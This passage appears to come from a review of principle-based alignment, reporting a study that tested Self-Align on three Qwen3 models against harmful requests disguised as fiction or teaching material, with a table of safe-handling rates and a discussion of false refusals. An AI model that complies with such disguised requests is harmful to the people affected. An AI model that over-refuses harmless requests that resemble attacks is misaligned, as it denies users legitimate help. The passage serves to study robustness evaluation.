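None of the papers on Dromedary, Dromedary-2 and Humpback measures how often the assistant resists deliberate attempts to get around its safety training. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested Self-Align against such attempts, as a baseline for their own method. They applied Self-Align to three Qwen3 models and tested them with harmful requests disguised as fiction or teaching material.

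| Model | Fiction and similar disguises, before | After Self-Align | Teaching material, before | After Self-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.8% | 41.9% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 48.1% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.4% | 55.7% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Self-Align barely changed the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. A short safety reminder in the prompt helped much more, raising the 8B model's share from 48.6% to 85.7% on the first set. This fits the earlier pattern, since the reminder is an instruction to be safe in every conversation, while most of Self-Align's principles are about other things.

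It is only indirect evidence about Dromedary, though, because the Qwen3 models were already trained assistants, so Self-Align had to change existing behavior instead of creating new behavior.

The researchers' own method involves a trade-off between safety and false refusals. More training examples raised the share of disguised requests that the 8B model handled safely from 63% to 98%, but beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind, it refused many more harmless ones. The version with the best balance had its largest increase in false refusals on harmless requests that closely imitate an attack. On XSTest, whose harmless questions merely sound dangerous, it answered 96%, compared with 97% before training.

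The comparisons with ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat in this section all date from 2023, and none involved deliberate attacks. For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one base model, one with written principles and one with human preferences, and give the same attackers the same number of attempts on each. They would also have to count how many harmless requests each copy refused.
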